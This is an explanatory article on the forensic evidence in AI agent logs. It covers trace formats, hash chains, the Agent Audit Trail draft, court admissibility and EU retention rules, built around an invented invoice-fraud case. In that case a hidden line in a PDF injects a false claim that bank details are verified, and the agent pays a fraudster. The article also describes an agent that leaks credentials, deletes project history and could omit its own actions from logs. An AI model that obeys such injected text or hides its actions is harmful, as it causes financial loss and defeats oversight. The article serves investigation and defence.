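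The table is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried it on a contested insurance claim. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, but the activity logs in that case are private, so they could mostly just list what an investigator would have to request. The table also has no row for human approvals, which matter more to an insurer than to an engineer. Pustozerova and colleagues collected 23 experts' views on security incidents in particular. Their list adds memory, the identity behind each action, and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. It is also untested, and they leave open which items should be mandatory.

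### Traces, spans and what a default installation omits

Engineers store most of these records as spans. A span is the timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It has a start time, an end time, an identifier, the identifier of the larger operation it belongs to (its parent), and a set of named fields. All the spans from one run share a trace identifier, so software can assemble them into a tree with the user's request at the top. An investigator can use this tree to connect a particular payment to a particular model call, whereas matching separate logs by their timestamps gives only an approximate connection.

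The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its semantic conventions define what the fields mean, so that different products record the same fact under the same name. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans (records of single operations) for model calls, retrievals and tool execution, and sets a requirement level for each field. For a model call, it requires the names of the operation and the provider, and recommends recording the model that answered, the temperature and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

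The fields an investigator would want most are "opt-in", which means that software leaves them empty unless someone switches them on. They include the messages sent to and returned by the model, the system instructions, the definitions of available tools, the arguments and results of tool calls, and the queries and documents in a retrieval. OpenTelemetry reasonably justifies this default on the grounds that the content is often large and sensitive, storage costs money, and regulations may restrict who can see it. The conventions exist to help engineers run software, and engineers can spot a slow model call, for example, without the text.

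The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, that they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August, and that content capture was still opt-in. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, a software vendor in this field, but has little reason to understate the standard's maturity. Greptime (2026), another vendor, found in May that the project had given no public date for a stable version. Field names may therefore change between the loss and the trial, and an expert will need to know which version the wholesaler's software used.

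Switching on content capture helps a great deal, but the record can still have gaps. The conventions allow software to truncate messages. A record of retrieved documents should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score for each one, but it may omit the text. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so the trace of a disputed payment can easily be missing. Neither OpenTelemetry nor Wang lists an operation for a human approval or a check against a payment limit, so the deployer has to define those spans itself.

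Somebody also has to connect each agent framework to the format. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time, because engineers must find suitable places in the framework to add instrumentation, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that work while engineers review the plan and the code.

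The EU's AI Act requires logs for certain systems, but according to Pustozerova and colleagues, the relevant articles don't prescribe specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could comply with those articles and still be unable to show what its agent read.

### The payment as a trace

The following invented trace covers the wholesaler's disputed payment. Span 1 is the parent of all the others. The fourth column shows what a deployer could save if it switched on content capture and added its own span for the limit check. The last column shows the main fields that would remain under the default conventions.

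| Span | Start | Operation | Full record | Default record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Agent run | Employee's user ID; message asking the agent to process new invoices and clear the queue quickly; system prompt, version 12, with the call-back rule | Operation name, conversation ID |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | Model call | Complete input; request to read the mailbox | Model name, token counts |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Tool call: read mailbox | Email and text extracted from the PDF, including the hidden line that the new bank details are already verified | Tool name, call ID |
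| 4 | 09:14:08 | Tool call: fetch purchase order | Order for $240,000; supplier's old bank account on file | Tool name, call ID |
| 5 | 09:14:10 | Model call | Complete input, with the results of spans 3 and 4; reasoning trace stating that the amounts match and the details are verified; request to pay the new account | Model name, token counts |
| 6 | 09:14:13 | Limit check | Amount $240,000; limit $250,000, settings version 7; no approval required | No span |
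| 7 | 09:14:14 | Tool call: send payment | Agent's own service account; payee, new account number, $240,000; bank's reference number | Tool name, call ID |
| 8 | 09:14:16 | Model call | Message to the employee that the invoice is paid | Model name, token counts |

With the full record, an investigator can establish that the hidden line reached the model, that the database showed a different account, and that the limit in force was $250,000. The log shows no call-back between spans 3 and 7, but this is good evidence that none was made only if the log is complete. The trace doesn't show whether the agent would have paid without the hidden line. The phrase "details are verified" in the reasoning trace suggests prompt injection, but a model that assumed this without checking could have produced the same words.

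The default log lets the wholesaler prove that a named model ran three times and that three tools ran without an error. It omits the payee, the amount, the hidden line, the call-back rule and the limit.

A chat transcript might help a little more with an allegation of misuse, because it would contain the employee's message and the agent's reply that the invoice was paid, but it is worse on the other points. An ordinary application log would contain a line for each request to the mailbox, the database and the bank, each with a success code. Both records could be accurate and still fit all five explanations. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads a hidden instruction in a software issue, leaks a developer's credentials and deletes the project's history. The agent had the developer's permissions, so the logs contain only "a sequence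 of seemingly legitimate tool invocations".

Some commercial products save more than the OpenTelemetry default. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* documents the log of an agent that handles technical incidents in Azure, the company's cloud service. The log automatically includes the input and output of every tool call, each human approval or rejection, and handoffs between agents, all linked by trace identifiers. For model calls, the listed fields include the model's name and token counts but not the prompt. With a log like this, the wholesaler could probably find the hidden line in the mailbox tool's output. It would need another source, such as a dated copy of the system prompt, to prove the call-back rule.

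### When the web page has changed

Suppose the agent had checked the new bank details on what appeared to be the supplier's website, and the hidden instruction was there instead of in the PDF. By the time the adjuster looks, the fraudster has removed the page or replaced it with a harmless one. The address and time of the visit prove that the agent requested the page, but not what the page contained. Even an adjuster who looked within the hour might see different content from what the agent received, since a website can serve one version to automated visitors and another to people.

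A public web archive is a partial remedy. Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived versions of a tool's public documentation from the time of an incident, which works well for pages that change every few months. However, an archived copy of the fraudster's page from a day earlier shows only what the archive's software received that day. A judge might infer that the agent received the same text, but the insurer could reasonably object that the fraudster may have added the instruction later.

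The reliable way to preserve the page is for the scaffolding to save it when the agent reads it. Ideally, the scaffolding keeps the raw file from the website and the text it passed to the model, along with the address and time. An expert can use the raw file to check where the hidden instruction came from, and the saved text to confirm that the instruction reached the model. If outside data has a version number, Pustozerova and colleagues accept that in place of a copy. Most ordinary web pages have no version number, so the deployer needs a copy.

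### When several companies run the agents

Now suppose the wholesaler's agent asks a verification company's agent to check the bank details, is told that the account is genuine, and pays. The wholesaler's log contains only the question and the wrong answer. The records that explain the error are on the verification company's servers, and the wholesaler may want to sue that company.

The W3C Trace Context format lets one system pass its trace identifier to the next along with a request, so that both companies record their spans under the same identifier and the records can be matched. According to Wang, the OpenTelemetry conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, include Trace Context. It works only if both companies have set it up, and it doesn't give either company access to the other's records. The wholesaler would need a contractual right or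 a court order to obtain the other company's records.

Wang also warns about gateways, the services that companies place between their agents and the models to control traffic and cost. A gateway can record what passes through it but not planning, retrieval or tool use that happens elsewhere, so a company that relies on its gateway's log may have a clear record of only part of the run.

Even complete records from both companies may be hard to reconcile. Pustozerova and colleagues mention delays, inconsistent clocks and conflicting data as ordinary features of distributed systems. If the verification company's clock is four seconds fast, its reply may appear to come after the payment it was supposed to justify. They also point out that harm can arise from the interaction between components that each perform as expected. For example, neither log would contain an error if the verification agent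 confirmed only that the account existed and the wholesaler's agent treated this as confirmation that it belonged to the supplier.

The wholesaler can at least save every message it sends to an outside agent and every reply, word for word, with the time and the other party's identity. It could then prove what it asked and what answer it received, which may be enough for its own insurer. It would need the other company's trace to prove why the answer was wrong.

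### Full text, redacted text and hashes

Keeping all of this text creates security and legal risks. A wholesaler's traces would contain bank details, employees' messages and suppliers' prices, so a copy of the log would be valuable to a thief. Data-protection law may also require the company to keep no more personal data than it needs. A deployer therefore has reasons to store less, usually by redacting the text or replacing it with a hash.

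Redaction removes selected parts of a log and leaves the rest readable. It can work well for an invoice agent, because the investigator seldom needs a complete account number if the last four digits show that it changed. But automatic rules can remove evidence. A rule that removes the body of every email because emails contain personal data also removes the hidden instruction. Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs for incident reports, with more complete logs available to investigators who need them. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence that a company preserves from the smaller part that it discloses. Under both proposals the full text still exists somewhere, whereas a company that redacts a log before storing it can't recover what it removed.

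A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, any change almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long, unpredictable text. If the wholesaler stores the hash of the invoice at 09:14 and produces the PDF six months later, an expert can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the same. A match is excellent evidence that the file is unchanged, provided that nobody has also replaced the stored hash. Engineers address that risk by linking hashes into chains.

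If the original text is lost, its hash still shows that some text existed, and an investigator can use it to check whether another copy is identical. But the investigator can't tell from the hash what the text said. Suppose the supplier finds a copy of the fraudster's email that differs from the agent's version by one space. The two hashes will look unrelated, so the wholesaler can't use them to show that the emails were practically identical. This problem is constant with web pages, because a date or an advertisement changes the hash each time the page loads.

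Hashing alone also gives short identifiers little privacy. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes and find the one that matches. Engineers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. An expert would then need the key to check a document against the log, and the key would normally belong to the policyholder.

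For production systems in which the full content is sensitive or bulky, OpenTelemetry recommends that the deployer store the text separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference to it in the span. The upload can run even for traces that the sampling leaves out, which removes one of the gaps in the default. This seems the best arrangement for an agent that moves money, particularly if the span also holds a hash of the text. Engineers can read the ordinary trace every day, and only an investigator needs to open the store. However, the text and the trace then have separate deletion schedules. If the wholesaler deletes the text after a month but keeps the trace for a year, an investigator who arrives in the sixth month will find the reference and the hash but won't be able to read the text.

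## Showing that a record is complete and unaltered

Suppose the wholesaler gives its insurer a full trace of the disputed payment. The trace has been on the wholesaler's servers since the loss, where several employees could have edited it. The insurer may question four properties of the record. Integrity means that nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. Completeness means that nothing is missing. Authenticity means that it comes from the system the wholesaler names, and not from a test copy or a text editor. Accuracy means that the events it describes happened.

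A record can have some of these properties without the others. If the agent's telephone tool reported a completed call while the line was dead, the log entry could be authentic and unchanged but false. A record can also be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the computer systems of England's courts service that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost. Cryptography provides strong evidence of integrity, helps to show authenticity and completeness, and does almost nothing to show accuracy.

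### Linking records with hashes

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If H is the hash function and r(N) is record number N, the link stored in record N is

p(N) = H(r(N−1))

Since p(N) is part of record N, each record's hash depends on all the earlier records. The table below shows a chain of three records from the disputed payment, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

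| Record | Content | Stored hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05, invoice read from mailbox | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:13, amount $240,000, limit $250,000, no approval required | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | 09:14:14, $240,000 sent to new account | b09a | 52d7 |

Suppose an employee later changes the limit in record 2 to $25,000, so that the payment looks like a fault in the installer's software instead of a wrong setting. The hash of record 2 becomes, say, 3f48. Record 3 still contains the original hash, b09a, so an expert who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

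A more careful employee would also replace b09a with 3f48 in record 3. That changes the hash of record 3, but no later record contains the old hash, so the rebuilt chain is consistent. The expert can detect the change only if someone out of the employee's reach kept the original final hash, 52d7. Deleting record 3 would be similarly hard to detect, because the first two records would still form a valid chain with no sign of a third.

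### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record. If the scaffolding signs every record, an intruder who lacks the private key can't produce valid signatures for an edited log. But the wholesaler probably holds the key, so it can change the log, rebuild the chain and sign it again. A signature proves only which key someone used, so the insurer still has to ask who had access to it.

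To get a trusted timestamp, the wholesaler sends a hash to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the record. If it stamped the hash 52d7 at 09:15 on the day of the payment, the wholesaler can't alter the limit a week later and get a token with the old date. Nobody at the wholesaler knew about the fraud at 09:15, so there was little motive to falsify the log. The token proves only that a record with that hash existed by 09:15. It doesn't prove that the record was true, or that the wholesaler didn't have a second version stamped in the same minute. If the wholesaler routinely sent each final hash to the insurer or another outsider, a second version would be hard to hide.

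Hash chains are also awkward to check when the log is long. If the payment is record 400,000 in a chain of a million, an expert who holds only the final hash needs the 600,000 later records to connect the payment to it. Those records would contain other suppliers' prices and bank details.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash, the root, is left. With four records, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the calculation is

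h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), root = H(h12, h34)

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the wholesaler supplies record 3, h4 and h12. The expert hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the root that an outsider has held since the day of the payment, record 3 was in the tree. The proof needs one extra hash for each level. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a million records (about 2^20) need about 20 levels. The proof therefore needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 function.

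A proof of this kind covers only events that the software put in the tree. The wholesaler also chooses which records to prove. It could show that the payment record is genuine and leave out the error message next to it, so the insurer would have to ask for every record from the disputed run.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs that uses hash chains, with optional signatures and timestamps. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one as a standard. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and carries the usual notice that others may cite it only as "work in progress". No IETF standard for agent logs currently exists, so an insurer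 cannot cite one in a policy.

Every record must have 12 fields. They identify the record, the session, the agent and the agent's version, and they give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. A "trust level" grades how strongly anyone has verified the agent's identity. Two more fields hold the identifier and the hash of the previous record, and the last states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The model's name, human overrides, signatures and outside timestamps are optional. The draft gives the link as

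prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS puts the previous record into one fixed layout, because the same data with different spacing would produce a different hash. SHA-256 then computes the hash, and "hex" writes it as 64 characters. The first record in a session has no predecessor, so its link is empty.

Sharif's worked example logs a £500 transfer in six records: the start of the session, a request for a sanctions check, the result, a decision to approve, the payment and the close. The software records the approval before the payment because a log written only afterwards can't prove that any control existed before the money moved. The draft requires this advance record for payments by systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. An invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so the wholesaler would have to adopt the practice voluntarily.

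The draft also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log. The payee and account number in the example appear only within a hash, so the wholesaler's claim would still depend on a separate store of the full text.

The closing record helps show whether records are missing from the end of a session. It contains a hash computed from all the earlier record hashes in the session, and it should also give the number of records. But the draft only recommends a closing record, and it has a procedure for sessions that crash, so someone who deletes the last three records could present the rest as a crashed session. Each session also starts a new chain, so the wholesaler could delete the entire disputed run and every other session would still pass verification. Sharif recommends keeping session hashes in a separate system that doesn't permit deletion, where a hash without a matching session would show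 that a session is missing.

An operator could also misuse privacy deletions to hide records. When data-protection law requires an operator to erase a record, the operator replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so the hash chain stays intact. A verifier can see that someone removed a record but can't recover it or check the stated reason.

Sharif notes that an agent that records its own actions could omit some of them, and prefers a separate gateway that writes a record before it forwards a request. If the gateway is the only route to the bank, the agent can't pay without leaving a record. But the wholesaler may own the gateway and hold its key, and it has an incentive to alter records even though the gateway's software, as the draft says, has none. A better safeguard, which Sharif also suggests, is to have an auditor or another outside party control a second store and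 to compare the two stores hourly or daily.

### Records that the policyholder does not control

None of these methods can correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. A bug might cause the scaffolding to log a limit of $25,000 while applying $250,000, and a hash chain would preserve the wrong figure. Records that other companies made for their own purposes are the best check on false entries and on events that the wholesaler's software never recorded. The wholesaler can't easily alter those records, and companies with no common interest are unlikely to have falsified matching entries.

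| Holder | What its records can confirm | What they usually leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Amount, account, time and the credentials used | Why the agent paid |
| Model provider | Time of each call, model version, token counts, and perhaps the text | What the scaffolding did with the answer |
| Email host | The message, its headers and the original PDF | Whether the hidden line reached the model |
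| Cloud platform | Logins, and changes to or deletions of stored files | Why someone changed a setting |

In the disputed payment, the bank's reference number links the trace to the bank's own records because it appears in both. The email host's copy of the PDF shows that the fraudster wrote the hidden line and that the wholesaler didn't add it after the loss. To show that the line reached the model, an expert could count the tokens in the stored input for the second model call, using the provider's method, and compare the total with the provider's recorded figure. If someone had inserted the line later, the total would probably be higher than that figure. This is only a consistency check, since providers may add some tokens of their own.

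The missing call-back is harder to confirm, since the telephone tool may have failed to log a call. The telephone company's records would show whether any call went from the wholesaler's lines to the supplier that morning.

Outside evidence is weakest for the approval limit. If the wholesaler kept the limit in a database on a cloud platform, the platform's log might show only that an administrator connected to the database on a given day. A dated email from the installer about the new setting could be stronger evidence. The provider may not be neutral, because a finding of model error may lead the wholesaler or its insurer to make a claim against it. The insurer should therefore treat the provider's account of its own model with some caution. The provider's routine billing records are more reliable because it made them before anyone complained.

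### Admission in American courts

In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence govern whether a judge or jury may consider the log. Many states have similar rules. Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An engineer from the wholesaler could explain how the scaffolding writes each span and how the company tested it.

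Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate from a qualified person in place of that testimony. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, usually by showing that the hashes of the copy and the original match. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. An engineer could honestly sign a Rule 902(14) certificate for a log that somebody altered before it was copied, because the copy would match the altered original.

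Some lawyers object to the wording of Rule 901(b)(9) because it mixes authenticity with accuracy. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses this criticism and a warning from the rules committee's reporter that abolishing the rule could cause trouble for "simple machine-generated evidence". A payment log is closer to that kind of evidence than to an AI system's opinion.

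Hearsay is a separate obstacle. It is a statement a person made outside court that a party offers to prove its content is true. Courts generally don't treat automatic log entries as hearsay, because software isn't a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

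A trace also contains human statements, such as a manager's typed reason for an override. Rule 803(6) admits business records despite the hearsay rule if someone with knowledge made them, or supplied the information, at or near the time, and if the business kept such records as a regular practice. The opponent can still have them excluded by showing that the source or how they were prepared was untrustworthy. A log that the wholesaler writes for every payment fits this rule well. A reconstruction that a consultant prepares for the claim generally doesn't, and the consultant would normally have to testify as an expert.

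The wholesaler's log would probably be admissible under these rules, and the parties would then argue about how much weight it deserves. Hashes, timestamps and the bank's records would matter most in that argument.

Proposed Rule 707 would add a reliability test for machine output that a party offers without an expert, but that would count as expert opinion if a human witness gave it. As published in August 2025, the proposal would have required such output to meet Rule 702's main standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Other critics feared the cost of experts.

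Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend it and redrafted it for further study. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes a 15 October panel where experts struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary software. By 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rules project.

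Even if the redraft became law, it would probably not apply to most of the wholesaler's trace. A record that the agent sent $240,000 at 09:14:14 isn't an expert opinion, even though an AI system produced the request. The rule would matter if the insurer gave the trace to an AI tool and offered as evidence the tool's conclusion that a hidden instruction had caused the payment, without an expert to defend it.

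### The Horizon cases and the English presumption

English criminal courts are more generous towards computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer worked correctly unless somebody shows that it may not have. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that the computer worked correctly. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission was wrong to reason from simple breath-alcohol testers.

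The Post Office's Horizon accounting system is the clearest evidence against the presumption. Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Before section 69 was repealed, the Post Office had complained that it was "somewhat onerous", according to Computer Weekly. In 2019 the High Court examined Horizon in the subpostmasters' group civil case. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* reports that the judge concluded software errors could have produced the apparent shortfalls. The judge also compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to a claim that the Earth is flat, as Marshall recalls in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice*.

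Hundreds of people have since had their convictions overturned. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it would have preserved each false shortfall exactly as Horizon calculated it. In principle, as Counsel points out, a defendant needs only modest evidence to rebut the presumption. But that evidence is mostly error reports, test results and change logs held by the company that runs the software. An insurer that doubts the wholesaler's agent log is in a similar position, although it has more money than a subpostmaster and may be able to rely on a cooperation clause in the policy.

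Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice closed its call for evidence on 15 April 2025 and promised a summary of the responses "in due course". In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69, requiring prosecutors to show that their systems were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Peers were still arguing about the presumption on 10 March, and one warned that it made even less sense in an age of AI hallucinations and deepfakes (Parallel Parliament).

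The ministry's proposed boundary would also be hard to apply to an agent's logs. It would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely captures, such as emails and text messages. The wholesaler's trace contains both. The employee's message and the fraudster's invoice are captured text, while the payment request and the limit check are output. The reasoning trace is also output, but "working correctly" is an ambiguous test for it, because the logging software may have worked perfectly when it saved the model's false statement that the bank details were verified.

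The ministry's review and the proposed amendment concern criminal trials, but insurance claims are civil cases. The wholesaler would still be unwise to rely on the assumption that computers work, because any competent lawyer for the insurer would cite Horizon. It would do better to produce the bank's and the email host's records alongside its own.

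## How long records are kept and who can demand them

Several systems hold records of the disputed payment, and each deletes a record after a set period, counted from when the record was written. Some records may therefore be deleted before anyone notices the loss and makes a claim. Invoice fraud can go unnoticed for months, because the victim believes it has paid the genuine supplier, which has no reason to complain until its invoice is overdue.

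Suppose the agent paid the fraudster on 2 March 2026. The model provider deletes the text of each call after 30 days, the wholesaler deletes its traces after six months, and the genuine supplier allows 60 days' credit.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Provider's text | Wholesaler's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent pays the fraudster | Available | Available |
| 1 April | The provider's 30 days end | Deleted | Available |
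| 11 May | The supplier chases its money and the wholesaler discovers the fraud | Deleted | Available |
| 18 May | The wholesaler notifies its insurer | Deleted | Available |
| 17 August | The adjuster asks for the full trace | Deleted | Available for 16 more days |
| 2 September | The wholesaler's six months end | Deleted | Deleted, unless someone has stopped the deletion |
| 5 October | The wholesaler makes a claim against the installer, which asks who set the limit | Deleted | Deleted, unless someone has stopped the deletion |

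The provider deleted its copy 40 days before anyone discovered the loss, so nothing the wholesaler did after 11 May could have saved it. The wholesaler's own trace was still available for nearly four months after the discovery, and a single instruction to the engineer who runs the log would have preserved it. Legal deadlines are much longer than either retention period. English law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, so the claim against the installer could remain open for about five years after the trace was gone.

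Records are more likely to be deleted too early when an attack happens in stages. If the agent had saved a false note about the supplier's account in October 2025, the wholesaler would have deleted the trace of that run in April 2026, months before the trace of the payment was due for deletion. An investigator in May would find the note but not where it came from. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same point about the six-month minimum retention period in EU law, which may expire before anyone recognises a gradual compromise.

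### What the model providers keep

AI providers keep the text business customers send and receive mainly to detect abuse, and they set the retention period to suit that purpose. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for its programming interface (API) allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's commercial terms also set a 30-day period, but allowed it to keep text it had flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Google kept prompts and responses from its Gemini API for 55 days. Providers revise these terms, and a customer that buys the same model through a cloud platform may have different ones, so the investigator needs the contract that applied on 2 March.

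Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store the text after returning the answer. Companies with sensitive data often want this because a provider can't leak or hand over text it hasn't kept. Some features fall outside these contracts because they require the provider to store a conversation or file for later use.

Zero retention removes the best independent copy of what the model received and leaves the insurer with little more than the provider's token counts. A company that chooses zero retention has more reason than others to send hashes of its logs to a third party every day.

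A provider also has no general duty to keep a customer's text just because the customer has lost money. The wholesaler has to ask the provider to keep the text while it still exists. If the wholesaler had discovered the fraud on 20 March, an immediate request that identified the run might have saved the provider's copy.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so a bank that used an agent to score loan applicants would have to comply. Paying suppliers' invoices is probably not on the list, in which case the wholesaler's six-month retention period would be its own choice.

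These are the main provisions on records and investigations, with the date from which each applies to Annex III systems.

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
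| 21(2) | Provider | Give a competent authority access to those logs on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | Provider | Investigate a serious incident without disturbing the evidence | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

The first five would also have applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that were to enforce the rules. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, which Annex I covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

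The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a minimum of six months, but it also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a regulator could argue that six months is too short for an agent whose mistakes take a year to surface. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override this minimum. The provider's duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* has nearly the same wording. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so if a bank's agent relies on services from four other firms, there may be no firm that has to keep the whole trace. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

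Article 73 is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule at the wholesaler would help keep a well-meant repair from erasing the record of the old approval limit. But serious incidents are events such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a misdirected payment would rarely qualify.

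The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected loan applicant could ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle the applicant to the log. None of these articles gives an insurer a right to see anything, although an authority that has used Article 21(2) may publish findings that an insurer can read.

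### A duty to log, with little said about content

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the applicant's right to an explanation now comes about sixteen months before anyone must keep the records that could support one. The criticism is right about the dates but may overstate how much of the Act is in force, because the rules that define a high-risk system have also been postponed. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the new date. A bank with an existing scoring agent could therefore argue that Articles 73 and 86 don't bind it yet. A court might reject that reading, since both articles would then apply to very little until late 2027.

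Mahale's main argument is about what a log must contain once the duty applies. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, and sets no minimum list for any other Annex III system, including credit scoring. A provider could log enough to show that its agent is generally reliable without being able to identify the document or tool call that led to a contested refusal.

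Laws of this kind leave the detail to technical standards. Mahale found that the European Commission's request to the standards bodies specifies logging in only 32 words and refers them back to Article 12. The bodies have still drafted a standard, prEN 18229-1, and its public enquiry closed on 20 August 2026. The text isn't public, so it may contain the list that Mahale finds missing. As of 9 September, Mahale had found no harmonised standard under the Act in the Official Journal. Until one appears there, a provider that follows a standard gets no legal presumption that its logs are good enough.

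Mahale also objects that the Act requires general documentation of how a system works to be kept for ten years but allows the log of what it did on a particular occasion to be deleted after six months. Mahale proposes keeping both for the same period, as part of a longer specification for replaying an agent's decisions. An investigator would prefer that, but Mahale acknowledges not having analysed whether data-protection law would allow logs to be kept for ten years.

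### The Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 lets some claimants seek records directly from a manufacturer. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state has done so, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait.

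The directive would not help the wholesaler. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. But an insurer that has paid such a person can take over the claim. Suppose an AI agent switches off a home's heating during a frost, the pipes burst, and the home insurer pays €30,000. The insurer could then pursue the agent's manufacturer and would want the agent's logs.

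Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, which matters if the log runs to thousands of pages. The manufacturer can ask for the claimant's evidence under similar conditions.

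Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. However, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. A recital gives a product without legally required logging as an example of the second case, so this presumption could apply from December 2027 to a high-risk system that does not comply with Article 12 of the AI Act. Once the claimant has shown a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

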